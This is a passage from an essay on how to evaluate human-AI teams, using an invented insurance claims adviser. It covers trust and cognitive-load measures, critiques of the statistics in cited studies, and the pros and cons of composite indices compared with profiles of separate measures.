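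Tests with people are expensive, so *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing the AI alone first, then with simulated users, and finally with real people when it is close to deployment. The paper warns that simulated users probably underrepresent fatigue, emotion and bias. Simulations may therefore help an insurer discard a bad design, but they are a poor source of evidence on cognitive load, trust or stress.

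### Order and timing

Researchers have to measure the baseline before people depend on the AI, but they often leave it out. Only about five of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested whether people did better with advice than without it.

People should rate their cognitive load right after the task, before any quiz or feedback on their performance. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 professionals in two-hour sessions. Participants completed a survey on their skills and trust, analyzed data with an AI agent for 30 minutes, did related work without AI for 30 minutes, then completed a second survey and an interview. The work without AI was a good addition because it tested whether people could improve a plan and find flaws in an analysis by themselves. But participants rated their cognitive load only after this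 work, so the ratings may partly describe it.

Load ratings are most informative when the same people work under both conditions, but trust carries over from one condition to the next, so *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) used separate groups. An insurer can have every reviewer work with and without the AI adviser, since there is no AI to trust in the condition without it. To compare two versions of the adviser, it would do better to give each version to a different group of reviewers.

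The timing of a trust survey also affects its results. Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, surveyed 71 students before a lecture on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, at the end of the lecture and after a ten-day project. About half had never used Copilot before, so their first ratings mostly reflected expectations. Average trust rose over the study, but after the project students stressed that Copilot needs a competent programmer to check its work, which few could have learned from a lecture and a short exercise.

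### A set for the laboratory and one for the workplace

For the invented claims adviser, these two sets would be reasonable:

| Stage | Laboratory test, two hours | Workplace trial, six months |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | Practice, including one very easy and one very hard claim | A month of accuracy, time and burnout scores |
| During the work | Logs, accuracy and time | Logs, time, and an audit of randomly chosen claims |
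| At intervals | Raw TLX after each block of claims, and the three-item trust scale after blocks with AI | Raw TLX and the three-item trust scale every two weeks, and the four-item burnout scale every month |
| At the end | The 12-item trust scale and a short interview | The 12-item trust scale, a batch of claims without AI, and interviews |

In the laboratory, each reviewer would do three blocks of claims in random order: one alone, one with the advice visible immediately, and one with the advice visible only after a first answer. RAIR and RSR would come from the block with first answers. Accuracy, time and load would come from the other two, because giving a first answer takes time and may add effort. Three Raw TLX forms would take about four minutes at the median speed that Pahr and Di Bartolomeo measured. The batch needs enough AI errors for a useful estimate of RSR.

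The workplace set leaves out first answers because collecting them would slow down every claim for six months. The audit has to include claims on which the reviewer accepted the AI's advice, since any unnoticed AI errors would be in those claims. The auditors should not know whether the reviewer had access to the AI adviser. Teams would start using the adviser at different, randomly chosen times. Someone outside the company should collect the questionnaires, so that staff can answer honestly.

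Neither set includes a wearable, because its readings would be hard to interpret and using them to infer stress at work could be illegal in the European Union.

### Pay, effort and accuracy in one experiment

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested whether pay affects how much people rely on AI. They recruited 180 people online and gave them five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, people saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could either accept the answer or classify the photograph themselves. The researchers picked photographs that they expected people and the AI, each working alone, to classify correctly about half the time.

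Three groups of 60 had different pay schemes with the same maximum. One earned 6p per right answer. Another earned 3p, plus 3p if they had chosen to solve the problem themselves. The third earned 3p, plus 6p if they had chosen to solve the problem themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

| Result | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
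| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers in five minutes (approximate) | 16.3 | 17.0 | 15.4 |
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| NASA-TLX (average rating) | 4.18 | 4.20 | 4.58 |

The group with the targeted bonus had the highest accuracy but gave the fewest correct answers in total, because its members worked more slowly. An employer who cares about errors would prefer that scheme, but one with a long queue might not. Combining accuracy and output into a single score would hide this choice in the weights.

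Holstein and colleagues conclude that the targeted bonus improved accuracy, but their evidence is much weaker than it looks. They report a difference of 0.09 standard deviations with a *t*-value of 5.0. With 60 people per group, a difference that small gives a *t*-value of about 0.5. A value of 5.0 would require more than 6,000 people per group, so the analysis probably treated statistical weights as numbers of people. Calculated the usual way, the bonus's true effect on accuracy could be anywhere from a loss of about three percentage points to a gain of about five. Even the gain on photographs where people tend to beat the AI (from 49.9% to 57.3%) could be due to chance.

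On photographs where the AI tends to beat people, the targeted bonus reduced direct acceptance from 73% to 52%, a fall far too large to be chance. But accuracy rose from 81% to 87%, so the fall doesn't mean that people ignored the advice. Some people evidently clicked "solve" and then gave the AI's answer to collect the bonus, and several said so in their comments. Matching answers don't prove that someone copied, since a person who works honestly will also match the AI when both are right. The researchers could have estimated copying by showing the same photographs to people without advice and measuring how often their answers matched the AI's.

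The higher load with the targeted bonus has a *p*-value of 0.027, which is borderline because the researchers compared two bonus schemes with the baseline. They estimate that load explains about 26% of that group's lower output, with an uncertainty range of −154% to 225%. People rated their load after the five minutes were up, so running out of time may have raised some people's ratings.

### Trust, load and heart rate in a flight simulator

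Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, used more kinds of measure with fewer people. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience flew an F-16 simulator while directing four uncrewed aircraft. In each of four missions, they had to decide whether each of five signals came from enemy air defences or a decoy. They were shown an AI confidence score, which was accurate in some missions and misleading in others, and they learned the correct answer after each decision. To increase load, the researchers added hostile boats to avoid in two of the missions.

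Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on a tablet during the flight, and the rating box blinked after 45 seconds to remind them. A wrist device recorded their pulse and skin conductance. After each mission they filled in a longer trust questionnaire and the NASA-TLX. The session took two hours.

Most measures changed with the quality of the AI's recommendations. Average trust during the flight was 3.82 when the recommendations were mostly good and 2.37 when they were mostly bad. People also followed more of the good recommendations and identified more signals correctly when the recommendations were mostly good. The two trust measures correlated at 0.59. However, the paper's design table and results section describe the AI's accuracy differently for two of the four missions, so it is unclear exactly what these averages compare.

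Scores on the longer trust questionnaire correlated at 0.48 with following the AI and 0.41 with identifying signals correctly, while the trust ratings made during the flight had no significant correlation with either. The questionnaire may be more precise because it has many items. People also filled it in after learning how each decision had turned out, so good results may have raised their trust. To help distinguish these explanations, the researchers could use each rating made during the flight to predict the same person's next decision. However, five decisions per mission are very few for this, since a single decision makes a 20-percentage-point difference to the share of advice followed.

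NASA-TLX added little. In one mission, people with higher scores followed fewer recommendations (−0.51) and identified fewer signals correctly (−0.45), but the researchers found no such link in the other three missions. They suspect the boats did not make the task hard enough. A pilot study could have revealed this.

The wrist device was the least useful measure. The simulator's metal shell blocked its wireless signal and the experimenters made mistakes, so only the pilots' heart data were usable. Their heart rate differed by only about 0.07 standard deviations between the 30 seconds before they learned the result of a decision and the 30 seconds after. The low *p*-value probably comes from counting thousands of readings from at most 14 people. Surprise or hand movements could also have caused the difference, so it is very weak evidence that heart rate measures trust.

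### Reading the main conflicts

If accuracy and load both rise when the insurer introduces the adviser, reviewers may be checking the advice carefully, or they may just be accepting good advice while a confusing screen makes the work harder. RSR helps separate these explanations. If reviewers now reject more of the AI's errors and open more documents, according to the logs, the extra effort is probably helping them catch those errors. If RSR hasn't changed and the whole gain comes from following correct advice, the insurer could give half the reviewers a simpler screen. If their load falls without a drop in accuracy, the extra effort was unnecessary.

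If cognitive load falls and over-reliance rises, reviewers have probably stopped checking the AI's advice, though its errors may instead have become harder to spot. To tell which, the evaluator can plant a few errors that any reviewer who opened the file would notice. Reviewers who miss these errors are not checking, while those who open the file and still accept wrong advice may need training.

People who don't look may have a sensible reason. Holstein and colleagues show that someone who wants to maximise their own payoff will accept advice without checking if

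*A* ≥ *H* − effort / stakes,

where *A* is the AI's chance of being right, *H* is the person's own chance if they do the work, and the stakes are the reward for a right answer plus the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose that checking costs a reviewer effort worth 20 cents, a right decision earns them $1 and a wrong one costs them $1. The last term is 0.20 / 2 = 0.10, so a reviewer who would be right 75% of the time should accept any advice that is at least 65% likely to be right. Training would not change this calculation, but a smaller caseload or a greater reward for catching errors might. The insurer could test this by giving some reviewers more time per claim and seeing whether they open more files.

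When trust rises and reliance stays the same, often only attitudes have changed. But a reviewer who already followed nearly all of the advice had no room to follow more, so the evaluator should look at claims on which the reviewer's first answer differed from the advice, especially those where the reviewer was unsure. Trust may also have changed how much people check. The logs in the study by Villavicencio and colleagues could have shown such a change even though agreement was the same. If neither checking nor switching to the advice has changed after several weeks, a change in attitude is the best explanation.

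Among the professionals studied by Ma and colleagues, those who trusted the AI more felt more confident and reported lower load, but their work was no better. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed during the task. When what people say about delegating conflicts with the logs, the logs are better evidence of what they did.

### Chance findings, novices and novelty

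The more outcomes an evaluator tests, the more likely it is that one will seem to change by chance. If the AI has no effect and the evaluator tests *k* unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^*k*.

Testing ten independent outcomes at the 5% significance level gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Villavicencio and colleagues compared three ways of displaying uncertainty with a baseline on ten outcomes per question. Those 30 comparisons would produce one or two false alarms on average if the displays had no effect. They report six differences from the baseline, so some are probably real, but nobody can tell which without a new study. They also separated the analyses they had planned from those they thought of later, which helps readers interpret the results.

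Naming one main outcome in advance avoids most of this problem. The other outcomes can then suggest explanations to test later. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends a stricter threshold of *p* < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects. The rise in load in Holstein and colleagues' experiment would not meet that threshold.

Novices are cheaper to recruit than professionals, but they may use AI differently. In Ma and colleagues' task, the AI's default solution reported a meaningless accuracy of about 90%, and 11 of the 20 participants submitted work with this flaw. Novices copied the AI's output more often than experts, who were more likely to break the problem into parts and question the AI's assumptions. A test on novices could therefore exaggerate how readily experienced reviewers would accept bad advice.

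Including a few professionals in the sample does not solve this. The pilots in Scielzo and Lin's study reported a greater general tendency to trust technology than the other participants, but they were also 17 years older on average, so their profession may not be the reason. Testing whether an effect differs between two groups takes about four times as many people as testing for the effect itself. An insurer would do better to use novices to find faults in the procedure and then run the main test only on its own reviewers.

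Effects can also fade or grow with practice. People may try harder at first because the software is new or they know someone is watching. Trust can grow over time even when people recognise the AI's faults, as it did among logistics professionals in a field study by Kahr and colleagues, described in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026).

Because teams in the workplace trial start at different times, in any given week some will be in their first month with the adviser and others in their fourth. This lets the insurer separate the effect of practice from that of a busy season. The National Academies recommend user testing before releasing any software update that changes how users interact with the system. The insurer could do this by repeating a short version of the laboratory test with a few reviewers.

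## Combining the measures into one index

An insurer choosing between two AI advisers may find in testing that reviewers are more accurate with one but better at noticing mistakes with the other. A composite index combines the results into one number, so the insurer can buy the tool that scores higher.

Governments and international bodies have long used such indices to compare countries, for example on technology or competitiveness. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) sets out ten steps for building one. The result depends largely on four choices: which direction counts as good for each part, how to put the parts on a common scale, how much weight to give each, and how to combine them.

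Suppose the insurer has scored both advisers from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) on four parts:

| Invented case | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Trust calibration | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Low load | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Low stress | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **Average with equal weights** | **0.625** | **0.600** |
| **Average with weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1** | **0.61** | **0.66** |
| **Geometric mean with equal weights** | **0.58** | **0.59** |

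From the same measurements, Tool A ranks first with equal weights, but Tool B ranks first if performance and calibration count for more, or if the insurer uses a geometric mean.

### Four choices that affect the result

A higher score has to be better on every measure, so the insurer reverses load and stress. For example, a Raw TLX score of 30 out of 100 becomes 0.70 for low load. Both too much and too little trust are bad, so the insurer can score how close stated trust is to the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right on 80% of claims, a reviewer who expects either 90% or 70% is off by 0.10 and scores 0.90. The index treats these reviewers as equally good, although the overconfident one is more likely to miss the AI's errors and the doubtful one is more likely to reject good advice.

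Scaling can change how much a part counts in the index even when its weight stays the same. If Raw TLX falls from 45 to 30, the low-load score rises by 0.15 when scaled over the full TLX range of 0 to 100. If the insurer instead sets 0 and 1 at the worst and best scores it has seen, 60 and 20, the same fall raises the low-load score by 0.375, so load counts two and a half times as much. The OECD notes that this method, min-max scaling, can increase the influence of parts whose scores lie close together.

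Min-max scaling can also make the choice between two tools depend on a third. With only A and B, the better tool on each part gets 1 and the worse one gets 0, so A wins by 0.75 to 0.25. Now add a poor tool, C, that scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. C widens the range for performance, load and stress, which shrinks B's scaled shortfalls on those parts. B rises to 0.80 while A stays at 0.75, so B now wins. Using fixed endpoints chosen before the test avoids this.

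Weights, including equal weights, are value judgements whichever method produces them, as the OECD points out. If accuracy and Raw TLX both run from 0 to 100, equal weights mean that a ten-point fall in load makes up for ten more wrong decisions in every 100 claims. Few insurers would accept that trade-off. Economists can add up very different goods in gross domestic product by using prices as weights, but a reviewer's stress has no market price that could be used to weigh it against correct claims.

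An index's stated weights may not be the ones that determine the score. *CRiDiT* (2026), a system for tracking whether people's trust in an AI matches its trustworthiness, combines people's behaviour with their own ratings. It starts with weights of 0.7 for behaviour and 0.3 for ratings, then squares them and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives effective weights of 0.845 and 0.155. The paper gives both pairs, but a reader who noticed only the first would think the ratings counted about twice as much as they do.

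An ordinary average lets a good result on one part fully compensate for a bad result on another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, penalises imbalance. For tool A, raising calibration from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.043 to the geometric mean, while raising performance from 0.9 to 1.0 adds 0.015. With an equally weighted average, either improvement adds 0.025. Even a geometric mean allows some compensation, so neither method suits an insurer that would reject a poorly calibrated tool regardless of its other scores.

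### Parts that should agree and parts that need not

In a reflective score, such as one from a trust questionnaire, the items are all signs of one underlying thing. Someone who trusts the AI more should agree more strongly that it is dependable and that they feel confident in it, so the answers should correlate. Cronbach's alpha is therefore a sensible check, and dropping one of several similar items changes little.

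The parts of a formative score define what it measures. For example, a household's cost of living includes rent, food and transport. These costs do not have to rise and fall together, so they could still be added up if alpha were low. But leaving out rent would change what the total means.

The OECD left fuller discussion of this distinction to later editions of its handbook. The distinction matters for human-AI teams because a reflective index of performance, calibration, low load and low stress would need some underlying quality, perhaps "good teamwork", that improves all four together. There is little evidence of such a quality. In *PPTP* (2025), people worked with a robot at three levels of difficulty, and their trust and cognitive load both rose with difficulty. *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) compared three versions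 of an AI. The version that people rated highest for "I can rely on the AI" also had the highest NASA-TLX load, at 65.2 compared with 61.4 and 55.8 for the other two.

Those studies measured how much people trusted the system, not whether it deserved their trust, so they are only indirect evidence about calibration. But even different measures of load barely agree with each other, and in BCG's survey people whose load had risen were more likely to enjoy their work. The parts can also affect one another. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) takes it as established that load affects trust in automation, and investigates how. A simple reflective model leaves out such effects, because it assumes that the parts are related only through the one underlying quality they all reflect.

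An index of these four parts therefore has to be formative, which makes it harder to justify. The insurer first has to define a good human-AI team. It then has to explain why each part belongs in that definition, check that nothing essential is missing, and decide how much of one part it would give up for more of another. It cannot settle these questions with statistics. For example, if it left out fairness to claimants, the correlations among the other parts would not reveal the gap.

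### Cognitive efficiency

Cognitive efficiency combines only performance and load. The reason for combining them, according to *Exploring Multidimensional Approaches to the Efficiency of Instructional Conditions* (2004), is that a load score means little without the performance that went with it, and the reverse. Paas and Van Merriënboer proposed the measure in 1993 for research on teaching. The usual formula is

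efficiency = (*z*ₚ − *z*ₑ) / √2,

where *z*ₚ and *z*ₑ are a person's performance and effort, each measured in standard deviations from the group average. Dividing by √2 turns the score into a distance on a graph of performance against effort, from the line where the two are equal. It has no effect on anyone's rank.

Suppose an insurer's reviewers judge an average of 74 claims in 100 correctly, with a standard deviation of 5, and have an average Raw TLX score of 40, with a standard deviation of 10. A reviewer who gets 79 right and has a Raw TLX score of 45 is 1 standard deviation above average on performance and 0.5 above on load, so the efficiency score is (1 − 0.5) / √2 = 0.35. A colleague who gets 74 right with a Raw TLX score of 35 also scores 0.35. The efficiency scores alone don't show that the first reviewer is more accurate but has a higher load.

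The group's average efficiency is always zero, because each score is relative to the group. If a new AI helped everyone equally and the insurer standardised the results afresh, efficiency would appear unchanged. The insurer can avoid this by keeping the averages and standard deviations from before it introduced the AI.

Some researchers divide performance by effort instead. *Direct and Constructivist Instructional Design* (Orru and Longo, 2020) uses this ratio to compare two ways of teaching. In our example, the ratio is 79 / 45 = 1.76 for the reviewer and 74 / 35 = 2.11 for the colleague, so the colleague now looks clearly more efficient. The ratio assumes that a load of 40 is twice a load of 20, which nobody has shown for NASA-TLX. *Conceptions of Efficiency*, which compares three ways of calculating efficiency in learning, reports little consensus on how to define, measure or interpret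 efficiency.

*Application Of Cognitive Load Theory To Develop A Measure Of Team Cognitive Efficiency* (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2013) extended the idea to teams by combining each member's load with the whole team's performance. *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams* (Mullins and Fiore, 2025) used this version with 28 US soldiers in two teams of 14. Each team carried out ten simulated combat missions in crewed and robotic vehicles. In half of the missions, software alerted the soldiers when it might help to switch tasks and let them reassign the work. Performance was the time a mission took, and load was each soldier's NASA-TLX score without its performance item.

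Efficiency was 0.54 standard deviations higher with the software. Mullins and Fiore conclude that the gain in team performance outweighed any increase in load, but they report only the combined score. Readers cannot tell whether the missions became faster, felt easier, or became much faster while feeling somewhat harder. An army deciding whether to buy the software would probably want to know which of these happened.

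The *p*-value of less than 0.001 also probably overstates the strength of the evidence. The analysis used up to 280 load ratings (28 soldiers after ten missions each) but only 20 mission times, because all 14 members of a team had the same time for each mission. The missions also had different routes and enemy positions. The statistical model accounted for repeated ratings by the same soldier but not for the shared times.

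Average efficiency rose from −0.70 to 0.00 in one team and from −0.27 to −0.07 in the other. Members of the team that gained more knew each other less well, and Mullins and Fiore suggest that the software made up for this. With only two teams, any other difference between them could explain the larger gain. Commanders gained much less than drivers and gunners, perhaps because commanders had to judge the software's suggestions before acting on them.

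### Scores for the whole team

The Extended Collaborative Intelligence Index (X-CII) is broader but has less evidence behind it. Torisan (2025), in *A Formalization of the Extended Collaborative Intelligence Index (X-CII)*, combines quality (*Q*), efficiency (*E*) and safety (*S*), each on a scale from 0 to 1, with a power mean:

X-CII = ((*Q*^0.25 + *E*^0.25 + *S*^0.25) / 3)^4.

An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary average, and an exponent close to 0 gives almost the geometric mean. With an exponent of 0.25, the index penalises imbalance slightly less than the geometric mean does. The same method gives A and B nearly equal scores, 0.592 and 0.594, when used on the four parts of the two-tool example.

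The index does not include trust, cognitive load or stress, and Torisan tested it only on simulated data. In the main scenario, the team's median score was 7.2% higher than that of the better of the person and the AI, or 3.8% higher when the person and the AI both used a better decision rule. These gains follow largely from the assumptions. The main scenario multiplies the team's raw quality by about 1.14. Even in the scenario Torisan calls neutral, the team's average quality in the published code is 60 before scaling, compared with 55 for the AI and 45 for the person. The simulation shows how the formula behaves under those assumptions, but not whether teams with higher scores do better work, and Torisan makes no empirical claims for it.

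In a version for healthcare, Torisan uses *E* for effectiveness instead of efficiency, so two hospitals could both report an "X-CII" and mean different things by it.

In *Assessing Performance in Human-AI Teams*, a talk hosted by the National Academies, Schelble (2025) presented a score from a 2007 study of command-and-control teams by Cooke and colleagues. The score starts at 1,000 and subtracts weighted penalties for missed waypoints (318.63), missed photographs (314.96), alarms (393.22) and warnings (112.02), so an alarm weighs about three and a half times as much as a warning. Schelble says the weights reflect priorities and should depend on the context, with accuracy counting most where errors have serious consequences and speed where time is short. The slides offer no evidence that these weights predict anything, and the two decimal places suggest more precision than a statement of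 priorities can have.

A penalty score of this kind is still easier to defend than an index that adds stress to accuracy, because all its parts are results of the same mission and a commander can say how bad each failure is. Schelble uses separate surveys to measure how people felt about the work.

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) takes a similar approach in a simulated search for targets. A team earned 10 points for each target it identified and lost 400 if the human player was destroyed, so 40 targets made up for the loss of the human. That trade-off may be acceptable in a game, and it is visible in the scoring rules. The researchers measured workload and trust separately here too.

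Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) describes a July 2025 survey of 1,800 employees that included stress in a single "AI value" score. The score combined answers on whether AI agents reduced employees' stress, made them more productive, improved the quality of their work and saved time, among other things. Employees whose managers visibly used AI scored 17 points higher, but readers cannot tell from the combined score whether those employees were less stressed or only felt faster. Because the same people answered all the questions about the same product, the score may mostly reflect how much they like AI.

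### Problems that better weights cannot solve

Lower load is good only up to a point, since reviewers who approve everything without reading it would also have a low load. The insurer could give full marks for a moderate load and fewer for a higher or lower one, but researchers have not established what level is best for office work.

The measures also overlap. The NASA-TLX includes items on frustration and performance, so an index that adds the full NASA-TLX to separate scores for stress and performance counts both twice. Mullins and Fiore were right to drop the performance item. Trust scores can overlap with performance too. For example, the trust questionnaire in *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) covers how well the robot performs its function.

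An index can also double count by including both a cause and its result. The OECD gives the example of an innovation index that adds research spending to the number of new products, although only the products show how well a country innovates. Similarly, a reviewer who learns when the AI fails will get more claims right, so an index that includes both trust calibration and performance counts the same improvement twice. Calibration is still useful because a short test may contain too few AI errors for poor calibration to lower accuracy much. The insurer should then weight calibration as a warning about future errors.

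The proposal by Fernando and colleagues would make this problem worse. Their system would use rules to classify trust as low, medium or high based on a person's workload, stress and emotion and on the system's performance. If an evaluator combined that estimate with load, stress and performance in one index, it would add hardly any new information about trust. Evaluators also couldn't use the estimate to study whether load affects trust, because the answer is already built into the rules.

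Measurement error can easily decide which tool scores higher. If each of the eight scores in the two-tool example has an independent standard error of 0.05, the equally weighted averages differ by 0.025 with a standard error of 0.035. The true difference could be anywhere from about 0.04 in favour of B to 0.09 in favour of A. Errors shared by several measures are worse because they don't cancel out. For example, a reviewer who fills in the trust, load and stress questionnaires on a bad day may give worse ratings on all three.

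An index also needs a value for every measure, so missing answers are a problem. The most stressed reviewers may be the least likely to fill in a stress questionnaire. If so, filling in the average score for them would make the tool look less stressful than it is, and leaving them out could have the same effect.

Finally, people may try to raise the score without improving the work. If managers' bonuses depend on the index, they can raise it most easily by letting staff know that they would welcome low stress ratings. A supplier could make its tool seem less demanding by hiding evidence that reviewers ought to check. In Holstein and colleagues' experiment, some people clicked "solve" and then gave the AI's answer because solving earned a bonus. An index that includes self-reports is especially easy to manipulate, because nobody can check what a reviewer felt.

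### When one number is useful

An index can still be useful. The insurer has to choose a tool, and if it doesn't write down its weights, its managers will weigh the results in their heads, perhaps differently from one meeting to the next. With an index, someone who thinks stress deserves more weight can raise that weight and see whether the decision changes. Mazziotta (2024) adds that people cannot take in more than three dimensions at a glance.

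An experiment can also use an index as its single planned outcome, which avoids the false alarms that come from testing many outcomes. The index may be more sensitive than its parts. Suppose an AI improves each of four unrelated outcomes by 0.2 standard deviations. Their average varies half as much as each outcome does, so the effect on the average is 0.4 standard deviations, and the experiment needs about a quarter as many people as a test of one outcome. But if the AI improves only one of the four, the effect on the average is 0.1, and the experiment needs four times as many people as a test of that outcome alone. An index is therefore a good main outcome only when the evaluator expects most of the parts to improve.

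The insurer should fix the index's parts, scales, weights and method of combination before it sees any results. Otherwise people can argue for whichever method favors the tool they prefer, such as equal weights for tool A or a geometric mean for tool B. Managers, reviewers and perhaps claimants' representatives should help set the weights, since the tools can harm them in different ways.

A sensitivity analysis then shows how much the result depends on these choices. If calibration gets more than about 29% of the weight and the other three parts share the rest equally, B beats A. If all possible sets of weights for an ordinary average are equally likely, A wins in 64% of cases and B in 36%. The exact weights would hardly matter if A won in 99% of cases, but with this split the insurer should conclude that the index does not settle the choice between A and B, and that it needs to decide how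 much it cares about calibration.

Setting a minimum for each part of the index prevents a high score on one part from making up for a very low score on another. If the insurer requires at least 0.5 on every part, tool A fails on calibration, however accurate its users are. But choosing a minimum is also a value judgement, and requiring 0.8 for performance would rule out tool B instead. The insurer should base each minimum on a harm it wants to avoid, such as reviewers missing more than a certain number of the AI's errors.

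The best evidence for an index would be that it predicts important later outcomes. The insurer could calculate it for each reviewer after the laboratory test, then check six months later whether it predicted audit errors, sick leave and resignations. The insurer should also check whether performance and stress, used as separate predictors, do as well without the index. If they do, there is little reason to keep it. None of the proposals described here has passed such a test.

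### A profile of separate measures

The alternative is to report the parts side by side. Lee's framework for judging whether a human-AI team is ready for real work does this with four groups of measures, most of which come from logs of people's decisions. Lee gives formulas for them but no overall score. For the invented reviewer, part of the profile would look like this:

| Group | Question | Example of a measure | Invented reviewer |
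|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | What happened? | Gain over the person alone and over the AI alone | +9 and −1 claims |
| Reliance | How did the person use the AI? | Share of right advice followed minus share of wrong advice followed | 91% − 70% = 21 points |
| Safety and harm | What went wrong? | Right first answers that became wrong after the advice | 6 claims |
| Learning | What changed over time? | Whether good habits carry over to new cases and new versions of the AI | Needs further sessions |

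A profile makes it easier to see what to fix. It would show Tool A's calibration score of 0.3, which an average of 0.625 would hide. The insurer could then ask whether training or clearer warnings might improve calibration before rejecting the most accurate tool.

Each measure still needs checking, even when it is reported separately. Lee interprets a larger gap between the share of right advice followed and the share of wrong advice followed as better calibration. But a reviewer who never looked at the advice would match it on 58 of the 80 claims where the AI is right and eight of the 20 where it is wrong, a gap of 33 percentage points. By this measure, ignoring the AI shows better calibration than the invented reviewer's actual behaviour, although it leads to nine fewer right answers. RAIR and RSR avoid this problem because they exclude the claims on which the reviewer and the AI initially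 agreed.

Lee presents no data on whether the profile predicts safe use, and describes it as a starting point. The profile also leaves out load and stress, so the insurer would have to add them. Managers still have to weigh the parts of a profile, and if they decide what matters after seeing the results, they can justify almost any choice.

Saisana and Tarantola (2002) recommend using a composite together with its parts. For the insurer, that would mean publishing the full profile, rejecting any tool that falls below a preset minimum, and calculating an index only if two or more tools remain. If the same tool wins under all reasonable weights, the insurer can buy it. If the winner changes, as it does between A and B, the managers have to decide openly whether they care more about accuracy now or about catching the AI's errors later.
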